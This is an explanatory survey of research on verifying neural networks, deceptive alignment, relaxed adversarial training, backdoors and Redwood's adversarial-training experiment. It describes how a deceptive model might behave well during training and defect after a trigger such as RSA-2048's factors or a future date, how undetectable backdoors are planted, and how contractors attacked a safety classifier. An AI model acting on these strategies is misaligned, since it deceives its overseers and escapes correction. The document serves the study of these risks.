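A search can miss a failure even within a tiny set of inputs. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe one such failure, involving an image of the digit eight, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Projected gradient descent, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no small change to the image that fooled the network. An exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

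Interval bound propagation applies interval arithmetic to a network, one layer at a time. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

Suppose the inputs are sensor readings of 0.6 and 0.4, each accurate to within 0.1. The engineers want to prove that $y$ is always positive.

1. The true value of $x_1$ is between 0.5 and 0.7, and that of $x_2$ is between 0.3 and 0.5.
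2. The sum $x_1+x_2$ is therefore between 0.8 and 1.2, and the difference $x_1-x_2$ is between 0 and 0.4. Neither is negative, so these are also the limits on $h_1$ and $h_2$.
3. The output is at least 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4, and at most 1.2 − 0, or 1.2.

Since $y$ can't fall below 0.4, the property holds for every pair of readings in the range. The same calculation works for large networks. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$ and adds $b$, then inputs within $r$ of their midpoints $\mu$ give outputs within $|W|r$ of their midpoints $W\mu+b$. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

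The limits are valid but loose. In this range, $y$ equals $2x_2$, so it varies only between 0.6 and 1.0. As with $x+(1-x)$, the calculation used two different values of the same input at once, taking $x_1$ as 0.5 for the lowest $h_1$ and 0.7 for the highest $h_2$. If the readings could be off by 0.3, the calculated lower limit would be −0.4 and the proof would fail, even though the true minimum would be 0.2.

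The problem grows with depth, because each layer starts from limits that are already too wide. Suppose each layer of a network computes the sum and the difference of two values, and no value falls below zero. The calculated range is twice as wide as the true one after two layers, 32 times as wide after ten and about a thousand times as wide after twenty. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", although it says they work well in practice.

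### Training networks to be verifiable

One remedy is to calculate tighter limits. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) let the values in different layers disagree with each other, but attached a price to each disagreement. In the small network, this means finding the minimum of

$$h_1-h_2+\lambda_1(x_1+x_2-h_1)+\lambda_2(x_1-x_2-h_2)$$

where each variable can take any value within its limits and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the prices. When the network really runs on these inputs, both brackets are zero and the expression equals $y$. The minimum is therefore a valid lower limit on $y$ whatever the prices are. If both prices are zero, the minimum is 0.4, as before. If they are 1 and −1, everything cancels except $2x_2$, and the minimum is 0.6, the exact answer.

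Finding dual variables that give a tight bound for every training example is slow, so Dvijotham and colleagues trained a second network, the verifier, to predict them. A bad prediction loosens the bound but can't produce a false proof. They trained the verifier together with the classifier, which learned to be both accurate and easy to verify.

| Images | Error rate on clean images, ordinary training | Error rate on clean images, verified training | Error rate under the strongest attack tried | Proved upper limit on the error rate |
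|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.77% | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| House numbers | 6.57% | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 26.27% | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

The last three columns describe the classifiers with verified training. Their true worst-case error rates lie between the figures in the last two columns. For digits, the guarantee came with little loss of accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the researchers knew of no earlier proof that limited worst-case error to below 100%, but the classifier misclassified more than half of the clean images. Verification could not prove any limit below 100% for similar networks with ordinary adversarial training.

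Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues found that simple interval bounds could do better. Their training program calculated a worst case for each image, in which the correct class got its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. It added the loss in this worst case to the ordinary loss. They began training without any changes to the images, then gradually enlarged the permitted changes and gave the worst case more weight. Training adjusted the networks so that the interval bounds became tight. For CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255 of the full brightness range, the proved limit on the error rate fell to 67.96%.

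### What verification can handle in 2026

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes state-of-the-art verifiable classifiers that are provably correct on about 35% of CIFAR-10 test images under changes of the same size, up from 32% in 2018. The 35% figure is an average over test images, and the proofs don't apply to new images.

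The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier, though some of those properties allowed changes to only a few pixels. It proved only 61.5% of the properties of two vision transformers, which have about 70,000 parameters each and use the same basic design as language models, though the organizers of that test had removed the easiest cases. Another program reported proving all the transformer properties, but that test may not reveal programs that wrongly report success.

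Most of the properties concern small changes to an input. Others set limits on a network's output, such as keeping the predicted settings of a power grid within tolerance. Some tests come closer to worst-case reliability by checking whether a simple control system stays safe when started from any state in a bounded region. This is feasible because two to six numbers describe the state, and engineers can write down which states are unsafe.

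Nobody can do the same for a language model. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a method that only queries the model would have to try every one in the worst case. A proof could avoid this by using the model's structure, but it would still need the specification that Christiano found lacking. The same sentence can be harmless in a novel and catastrophic as an instruction to a power station, so a formal rule would have to describe the output's effects on the world as well as its words.

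The competition's test closest to this problem uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. One must detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The proof covers a range of these numbers that includes many rewordings of the sentence, but it does not cover the language model.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) obtained guarantees for language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, but only for one prompt at a time. Their program explores the most probable responses first and separately adds up the probabilities of those that pass and those that fail a chosen check. If responses with a total probability of 70% pass and 5% fail, the chance of a passing response is between 70% and 95%. The guarantee is only as good as the check, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness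 has no complete formal specification.

### AI-written proofs about software

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much faster. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading AI models crossed a threshold in formal proof in late 2025. A separate program checks every step of a proof and rejects mistakes, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Programs that verify neural networks usually provide no checkable proof that a property holds, and several gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition. The competition's organizers hope to require such proofs eventually.

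AI has also made these verification programs easier to write. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and it came second in the competition. But someone still has to specify what to prove, and *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that complete guarantees are possible only for properties that people can state formally. Programmers can often state such properties for software, for example by requiring that a program never read outside its own memory. An AI could prove this about the software that runs a language model, but the proof would hold whatever the model's parameters were, so it would not limit what the model writes.

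## 2019: The RSA-2048 problem and relaxed adversarial training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explained how deceptive alignment could arise and why more training might not remove it. Earlier that year, Christiano had worked out his proposal for testing models against inputs that nobody can produce.

### Deceptive alignment

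Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with models that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search possible actions or plans for the ones that best achieve some internal goal. Training favors models that score well on the developers' objective, but a model can score well while pursuing a different goal. Usually the difference would eventually lower the model's score, and training would change the goal. A model that understood this could keep its goal by doing what the developers want for as long as they might modify it.

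The paper's example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. The developers want it to reach corner A, but it wants to reach corner B. It will run five times, and the developers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in either of those training runs, they will replace its goal with theirs, and it will go to A from then on. The agent therefore reaches B only once if it goes there immediately, but three times if it goes to A in both training runs and to B afterward. An agent that knows these rules and cares about all five runs will go to A throughout training and have a perfect training record.

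Deceptive alignment requires three conditions:

1. The model has a goal that extends past the next change to its parameters.
2. It knows that training selects for some objective, and has some idea what the objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

A model that fails the first condition has no reason to protect its goal, so it pursues the goal at once and training can correct it. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure what kind of training would produce such long-term goals, but they thought the most likely was a task in which actions have lasting effects from one episode to the next. The second condition seemed easier to meet. For instance, a model that forecasts technology stocks might receive data about current AI methods and infer from it how its own training works.

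A deceptive model also has less time for its task, because it spends some of its time looking for chances to defect. On a complex task this loss might be small. Hubinger and colleagues called their analysis speculative and wanted a better understanding of when training leads to deception and when it leads to the intended goal.

More training may not solve the problem. Once a model has its own reasons for doing everything the developers want, its real goal no longer affects its behavior, so gradient descent has little to correct. Adversarial training can teach a model what the developers want without making it want the same thing. Even when training detects a defection, the update may improve the model's planning instead of correcting its goal, and the model then makes fewer noticeable mistakes.

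A deceptively aligned model would look for signs that training is over. It might notice that it is in the real world instead of a simulator, that it has been running for longer than usual, or that its parameters have stopped changing. Developers can't remove every such difference, because they want the model to solve problems they couldn't give it in training. Hubinger and colleagues also listed the factors of a number called RSA-2048, a sign they took from Christiano.

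### A trigger that nobody can produce

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, published as a challenge to code breakers. A computer can multiply two such primes almost instantly, but no known method can recover them from their product in a reasonable time on existing computers. Even with small numbers, it is easier to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633 than to find the factors of 8,633.

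In his essay "Worst-case guarantees", Christiano imagined a model that makes use of this difference:

1. For each input, the model checks whether the input contains two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048.
2. If it does, the model behaves catastrophically.
3. Otherwise, the model behaves well.

An adversary could read and perfectly understand this program and still be unable to make the model fail. In practice, neither more time nor a better search method would help, unless the method was also a breakthrough in factoring. Adversarial training would therefore not change the model. But someone may publish the factors one day, and a news article containing them may then appear in the model's input.

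The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gave the example of a model that waits until a certain year to misbehave. An adversary can fool a careless model by typing a future date. A more careful model could check whether the news, prices and software versions in its input are consistent, and nobody in 2019 could have forged a convincing day's news from 2030. Researchers later trained models with a date as the trigger to test whether safety training would remove the behavior.

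With RSA-2048, the adversary can at least prove that a trigger exists, because mathematicians know that the number is not prime. For some other triggers, nobody has such a proof. A hash function, for example, turns any text into a string of bits that looks random, and a model's trigger could be a text whose 512-bit hash is all zeros. Such a text almost certainly exists, but nobody has proved it, and finding one by trial and error would take about $10^{154}$ attempts. Hubinger's example was a model triggered by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019 nobody knew whether such a proof existed.

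These cases make it hard to set rules for the adversary. If the adversary has to prove that its trigger can occur, it can't report the model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Without that requirement, it can name impossible conditions, such as an input that contains two different prime factorizations of the same number. Training would then penalize a model for behavior that could never happen.

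### RSA-2048 in December 2026

Nobody had publicly factored RSA-2048 by early December 2026, although smaller challenge numbers were factored that year. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported on September 3 that Eric Lu had factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the help of Claude and idle graphics processors, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the best general method for ordinary computers.

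In late November, false claims that someone had broken RSA encryption spread on social media. Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that RSA-2048 had been cracked, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for it. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that on December 3 a British official confirmed a new and valid discovery about encryption algorithms in current use, but declined to say which algorithms it affects.

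Christiano's argument would still hold if someone factored RSA-2048. Testers could then show the factors to every new model and train away that trigger, but a model could have a different trigger, such as the factors of a longer number or a message with a particular person's digital signature. Publishing the factors would also set off any model already in use that had the RSA-2048 trigger.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

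Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which makes the adversary's task easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. He called such a description a pseudo-input, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048." The overseer studies the model and judges whether it would misbehave on an input that fits the description. If so, the model receives a penalty, although nobody has seen it misbehave.

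Christiano set two requirements for the pseudo-inputs that the adversary may use:

- It must still be fairly easy for the model to behave acceptably on all of them.
- If the model behaves unacceptably on any of them, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

He used "unacceptable" behavior to mean much the same thing as "catastrophe" in his earlier work. He wanted a standard that would not make a hard task much harder, and he wanted people to be satisfied with any model that always met it and earned a high average reward.

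The two requirements conflict, because allowing more kinds of description helps the adversary but makes the model's task harder. At the extreme, the adversary could submit "a situation in which this model would want to kill everyone". Even a safe model fails on that description by definition, so Christiano had to exclude it.

Hubinger, who worked on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, preferred to allow any description and weigh it by how likely it is to come true. Write $\alpha(x)$ for the statement that input $x$ fits the description $\alpha$, and $C(M,x)$ for the statement that model $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$. For inputs drawn from those the model will meet in use, he approximated the chance of unacceptable behavior as

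$$P\big(C(M,x)\big)\;\approx\;\max_{\alpha}\;P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x)\big)$$

The first factor is the probability that an input fits the description, and the second is the probability that the model misbehaves on an input that fits. Let $x$ be everything a model will read in a year of use. If there is a 2% chance that $x$ includes the factors of RSA-2048, and the model is certain to misbehave when it sees them, the product is 2%. The description about killing everyone no longer needs a special rule, because its first factor is close to zero for a safe model, so it adds almost nothing to the penalty.

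Multiplying the two factors gives the probability that an input fits the description and makes the model misbehave, so the product can never be higher than the true chance of misbehavior. It equals the true chance when the best description covers every failure that could occur. Suppose the model has a second trigger, which also has a 2% chance of appearing and never appears together with the first. The true chance of misbehavior is then 4%. A description of either trigger alone gives only 2%, while the description "an input that contains one trigger or the other" gives 4%.

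Hubinger wrote that the approximation is exact only if some description matches the model's failures precisely. This condition is stricter than necessary, since a description may also include inputs on which the model behaves well. Even the description "any input at all" gives the exact answer, but it leaves the overseer with its original question. Hubinger recognized that either the adversary must find the failure when it writes the description, or the overseer must find it when it estimates the probabilities.

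The second factor is harder to estimate, because the overseer can't run the model on the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger gave two reasons for hope. A condition that the model can't test can't affect its behavior, so the overseer only needs to consider conditions that the model can recognize. And if the overseer is a team that includes copies of the model, as in Christiano's amplification, it should know about all of those conditions.

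### What a clean training record shows

A model may also misbehave at random, with no trigger to describe. Hubinger worked out how much reassurance a clean training record gives in this case. Suppose the model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability $p$ at every step, independently of the other steps.

1. Before training, the developers treat every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
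2. They then see $m$ training steps, all acceptable. A model with a given $p$ would produce this record with probability $p^m$, so high values of $p$ become more likely. By Bayes' rule, the new probability density is $(m+1)\,p^m$.
3. For a given $p$, the chance that the next $n$ steps in use are all acceptable is $p^n$. Averaged over the possible values of $p$, it is

$$\int_0^1 (m+1)\,p^{m}\,p^{n}\,dp=\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}$$

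4. The chance of at least one failure in use is whatever remains:

$$1-\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}=\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

If the model takes a million steps in training and a million in use, the chance of a failure is almost exactly 50%. If it takes only 1,000 steps in use, the chance is about 0.1%.

The assumption in the first step is pessimistic because it gives a new model an even chance of failing on its first step. Developers who have reason to think failures are rare could start from a more favorable assumption. The risk of disaster is also lower if a single failure is recoverable. Hubinger found that if a disaster takes $d$ failures, its probability falls from $\epsilon$ to roughly $\epsilon^d$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, a disaster that takes two failures has a probability of about one in a million.

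All of this depends on $p$ being the same in training and in use. A model that can tell the two apart may behave acceptably on every training step and unacceptably on the first step afterward. Its training record would look exactly like a safe model's, whether training lasted a million steps or a trillion. After a million steps, the formula would give a 0.1% chance of failure over the next 1,000 steps when the true chance was close to 100%.

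A deceptive model that can't tell the difference could still gamble. Suppose it wants to defect at least once in use, and fails if it defects during training. It then does best to choose the $p$ that maximizes

$$p^m\,(1-p^n)$$

which is the chance of getting through training and then defecting. The maximum is at $p^n=m/(m+n)$, so a model that gets through training defects in use with probability $n/(m+n)$. This is almost the same as the result for random failures. With a million training steps and 1,000 in use, the model would have a 63% chance of giving itself away in training and, if it survived, only a 0.1% chance of defecting later. Hiding the difference between training and use would therefore greatly limit what even a deceptive model could do. However, the model might save its defections for the most important inputs, where they would also do the most harm.

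### The recursion and oversight problems

The overseer in Hubinger's scheme consists of people working with copies of the model they are judging. Hubinger split the difficulty into two problems. The recursion problem is how to keep the overseer from misbehaving when the model does, since the copies may share the model's faults. The oversight problem is how even a trustworthy overseer can turn an unacceptable model into an acceptable one.

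His answer to the recursion problem was to rely on an older version of the model. Suppose the developers trust the current version, and know that training needs at least 1,000 steps to produce a model that could deceive an overseer built from it. They can then train for 999 steps and use that overseer to check the latest version. If it is unacceptable, they can test the version halfway back and keep halving the remaining interval, which will find the step where the problem began in about ten tests. They can then retrain from just before that step. The method requires the developers to know how many steps are safe before they have ever seen the overseer fail.

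The oversight problem is solved if four conditions hold, where $\epsilon$ is the highest chance of unacceptable behavior that the developers will tolerate:

1. Whenever the overseer thinks that the chance is below $\epsilon$, it really is.
2. For any model whose chance is above $\epsilon$, some description would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
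4. There is a good model, not too hard to find, that the overseer can confidently judge to be below $\epsilon$.

An overseer that distrusts every model it doesn't understand makes the second and third conditions easier to meet. Suppose $\epsilon$ is one in a million, and the overseer assumes a 10% chance of unacceptable behavior until it learns otherwise. A dangerous model then fails the overseer's check unless it persuades the overseer that it is safe, and the adversary only has to suggest a plausible way the model could behave unacceptably. But a safe model also fails unless the overseer can learn enough about it to lower the estimate by a factor of 100,000.

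Hubinger therefore considered the fourth condition the most critical, and thought the approach had little chance without much better transparency. The overseer would need more information about the model than the model itself has, and in particular would have to predict what the model would do in situations that nobody can create. Developers might achieve this by inspecting the finished model, by rewarding transparency in training, or by choosing a design that is easier to understand.

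Training on the overseer's verdict could also teach the model to satisfy the overseer without becoming acceptable. Christiano had warned of the same risk with transparency tools in general. When a reader raised this, Hubinger replied that the verdict only has to be reliable before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model is not trying to fool anyone, and developers face the more familiar problem of overfitting to the training signal. He hoped they could enforce some easily checked property that rules out deception, such as caring only about the present step.

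### Backdoors that inspection can't find

If a model's multiplication check for RSA-2048 isn't hidden, an overseer with good tools could find it and describe the trigger. The adversary could also skip the check by altering the model's internal activations, as Christiano had suggested in 2018. Cryptographers have shown that such a check can be hidden, which would make both approaches much harder.

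Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor so that it can turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few minor details. Their first method works on any model. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create:

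1. The altered classifier reads certain details of each application, such as the last digits of some of its numbers, as a signature on the rest.
2. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer that the company wants.
3. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original classifier.

If the bank can only submit applications and look at the answers, it has no practical way to find even one on which the two classifiers differ. Someone who has seen several backdoored applications still can't create a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a backdoor of this kind can survive gradient descent, so training the classifier a little further may not remove it.

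An expert who examines the network could still notice the signature check, and "an application with a valid signature" would then work as a pseudo-input. The second method removes this possibility for some simple models, which are trained by generating many random features and then learning how to combine them. The company follows the standard procedure on the bank's own data, but secretly replaces the random numbers with others that only look random. Even if the bank receives the complete network, the training data and the random numbers, no efficient test can tell whether there is a backdoor. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem related to those used in modern cryptography is hard to solve.

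This limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor through that method, no efficient test could distinguish the resulting classifier from a robust one, even though every input would have an adversarial example close to it.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested some defenses that don't require detecting the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the company carried out the training correctly. It could also add random noise to each application before classifying it, which can destroy a trigger made of small changes. The noise has to be larger than those changes, so the bank needs to know how large they can be. Too much noise makes the classifier useless.

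### Defense against a random trigger

The company in this example is malicious, whereas nobody intends to create a deceptively aligned model. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, connects the two cases through a game:

1. An attacker chooses an ordinary function.
2. A trigger is an input drawn at random, which the attacker then learns.
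3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on almost all other inputs.
4. A defender receives either the first function with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which.

Because the trigger is random, the defender can do better than guess. Suppose each function approves every applicant whose credit score is above some threshold, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The original threshold is 0.5, and the attacker may change the decision for at most 0.1% of applicants. If the trigger is a score of 0.8, the attacker would have to raise the threshold to 0.8, which changes the decision for 30% of applicants. Only triggers within 0.001 of the original threshold are usable, and a random trigger has a 0.2% chance of being one of them. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they would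 always pick one of those, and the defender could only guess.

Defense works here because the functions are so simple that changing one answer means changing many others. An attacker who could choose any function could change the answer on the trigger and nowhere else. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano et al., 2024) showed that when computing power is unlimited, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defense is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out what it does.

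The impossibility result rules out a method that could expose a backdoor in every possible program, however cleverly disguised. It leaves open whether a method could work on the networks that ordinary training produces, since gradient descent does not deliberately hide anything from an overseer, though a sufficiently capable deceptive model might.

Some backdoors are provably easier to recover. In many attacks on language models, the attacker only adds examples to the training data, so the model has to learn from them when to misbehave. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

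Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. This result doesn't apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which enter through the random numbers instead of the examples, or to backdoors that other researchers have written directly into a model's parameters.

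Kaneko's result makes it less likely that ordinary training examples could teach a model a trigger rule that nobody can recover. But a deceptive model that had memorized RSA-2048 and could multiply might be able to use the number's factors as its trigger without such examples. Kaneko's proof also assumes the defender starts with inputs that trigger the backdoor, and nobody can produce even one for RSA-2048.

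## 2021–2022: Experiments in high-stakes reliability

Relaxed adversarial training needs an overseer that judges behavior correctly, and it has to produce a model that never fails. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) proposed treating these as separate problems. A year later, the nonprofit Redwood Research tested adversarial training on the second problem, using a task that people could judge without special expertise.

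### Low stakes and high stakes

In Christiano's sense, a situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behavior matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. For example, when a shop starts selling something new, an AI that answers its emails may answer badly for a few days, until its developers train it on the new emails. Distributional shift does little harm here, and nobody has to anticipate difficult inputs.

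To state this precisely, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the AI outputs $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned model makes every later decision. Write $y_t$ for the AI's actual output and $y^*_t$ for the aligned model's. Since $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes aligned decisions from the next step on, it equals $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$. The total loss over the whole period is then the sum of the losses at each step:

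$$U_0(y^*_0)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\big]$$

Every term concerns an input that the AI actually received, so developers can train on it. Christiano aims to keep the total loss within a constant multiple of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, where $\rho$ is the largest possible loss from one decision and $k$ is the number of steps before training catches up. If $k=1$ and we ignore the constant, an AI that can lose at most one point per decision may lose 1,000 points over a million decisions, an average of a thousandth of a point each. If it can lose a million points on one decision, the formula allows a total loss of a billion points over the same number of decisions, which may be more than everything at stake.

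Gradient descent provably meets such a bound for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expected them to behave similarly and thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

Even in a low-stakes world, where every big change takes thousands of small steps, things can gradually go badly wrong if people don't understand what any of the steps does. The remaining problem is to find an objective that rewards the right decisions. Christiano started with this half because he could define it and did not yet know quite how to formulate the half about catastrophes. He also expected a good objective to be useful later as a specification for adversarial training or verification.

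Daniel Ziegler, who led Redwood's experiment, described the high-stakes half in an August 2022 interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. This half assumes, as Christiano's 2016 model did, that developers can judge any decision in training but not every decision in use, so the model has to get practically everything right on its own. Ziegler put deceptive alignment mainly in this half, because a model can behave perfectly under a perfect training signal and fail afterward. Redwood worked on the assumption that methods for the two halves could later be combined.

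### Black swans and adversaries

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed four research problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the security of a system's surroundings. It separated robustness from alignment, whereas Christiano had counted preventing catastrophes as part of alignment.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" includes both adversaries and "Black Swans", meaning rare and extreme events outside a system's experience, in its robustness problem. A self-driving car, for example, has to stop at stop signs, but not at one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Enormous amounts of driving data had not solved this. The paper calls for systems that are more robust than people, since whole societies had coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

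They also thought research on adversaries had concentrated too much on tiny changes to an input. Someone who writes malware, for example, doesn't care whether it closely resembles a harmless program, as long as the detector misses it. They warned, as FAR.AI would two years later, that learned reward functions have to withstand attack too. They also suggested that training against worst-case attacks might protect systems from rare natural events, an idea that Redwood's experiment tested on a small scale.

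### A story generator that must not injure anyone

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, took up a project that Christiano had proposed. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce a new injury to a person or animal or reveal that an earlier one was worse than it seemed. Illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut count as injuries. A sentence that breaks this rule represents a catastrophe in the experiment.

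The generator was a 2.7-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on fan fiction. The team left the generator unchanged and trained a 304-million-parameter model to classify sentences as injurious or safe. The system drew sentences from the generator until the classifier accepted one. It counted as a failure if the accepted sentence described an injury.

Nobody can write down a formal rule for what counts as an injury in a story, so people had to label the examples. Ziegler saw this as an advantage, because researchers might be tempted to call an automatic checker millions of times, which they couldn't do with a human judge.

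The classifier's first training set contained 166,210 labeled examples, about 10% of them injurious. Injuries are rarer than that in ordinary stories, so the team searched for passages likely to contain them, such as those that used the word "sliced" and mentioned a weapon but not bread. When labelers were unsure, the team counted the example as injurious.

Because the team made the early mistake of sorting the stories alphabetically before taking the first part of the list, the generator learned mostly from stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Ziegler acknowledged that the tests on ordinary stories might therefore cover only particular kinds of injury. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* nevertheless presented the project as a direct test of the old philosophical question of whether an AI can learn the boundaries of what people want from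 examples.

### A cautious threshold

The classifier gives each sentence a score, roughly its estimated probability that the sentence is injurious. A lower threshold for rejection catches more injuries but also discards more safe sentences. A classifier that rejected everything would never miss an injury, so the team also needed to measure the downside of caution.

The researchers had people compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones and choose the better continuation. If filtering doesn't lower quality, the filtered sentence should win half the time, counting a tie as half a win. They chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that the win rate stayed above 48%. This threshold was about 0.2%, so the system discards a sentence even if the classifier gives it a 99.7% chance of being safe.

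This caution barely reduced the quality of the output. The final system rejected about a quarter of all safe sentences, yet its output still won 49.4% of comparisons. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the system can usually generate another good sentence. Filan pointed out that a game like Go leaves far less freedom, since a player has to steer toward a win. Ziegler agreed and expected that a system could not be as cautious on such tasks without losing performance. The team also had not tried generating longer stories one sentence at a time.

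Repeated drawing also makes errors more likely when most continuations are injurious. Suppose the classifier accepts every safe sentence and misses one injury in a thousand. If 2% of a passage's possible continuations are injurious, about one accepted sentence in 50,000 contains an injury. In the middle of a sword fight, 95% of continuations might be injurious. The system then needs about 20 draws to find a safe one, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury, so almost 2% of accepted sentences contain an injury. The team therefore gave passages like this more weight when estimating how often the whole system fails.

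### Three kinds of adversary

The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

1. **Unaided people.** Contractors wrote passages of their own on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if they thought it contained an injury and the score was below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. **Automatic paraphrasing.** GPT-3, a much larger language model, reworded the passages that people had written. The team kept the versions that fooled the classifier and had people label them. People can check a passage much faster than they can write one, so this round produced 12,514 examples, though only 21% of them turned out to be injurious.
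3. **People with a rewriting tool.** Contractors started from an injurious passage and tried to disguise the injury. The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This round added 4,904 examples.

The tool was a modest version of Christiano's idea that access to a model's internals could help an adversary find likely failures. It found the influential words by calculating how much small changes to the classifier's internal representation of each word would affect the score.

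The list does not include a learned adversary like the one in Christiano's 2016 game. The team tried to train a language model as one but did not succeed. A program can also change words until the score falls, but a person still has to check that the text still describes an injury. If another model could check this reliably, the team could have used it as the classifier.

Redwood's researchers also argued against a learned adversary on the grounds that if it starts with the same knowledge as the classifier, the classifier could have learned to recognize any injuries the adversary can reliably produce. Filan objected that people would label the adversary's attempts, which would add information the classifier never had. Ziegler conceded that the argument was somewhat overstated and that such an adversary might be a good way to explore, but he still didn't expect it to produce failures reliably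 without much more data.

### Twice as long to find a failure

Ziegler and colleagues compared the original classifier with one trained on all three kinds of attack. They kept the number of training examples equal by removing an ordinary example for every adversarial one they added.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
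| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Safe sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Comparisons won by filtered sentences | 49.3% | 49.4% |

The times are averages, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. Adversarial training roughly doubled them and had no visible effect on ordinary performance. The tool offset most of this gain, since contractors who had it could break the improved classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than unaided contractors needed for the original. By these figures, the tool made attacks 1.5 to 1.7 times faster, while one of the researchers had guessed about ten times before measuring its effect.

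The team also tested each classifier against the attacks aimed at the others. The final classifier resisted most attacks aimed at earlier versions. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so adversarial training had introduced few new weaknesses.

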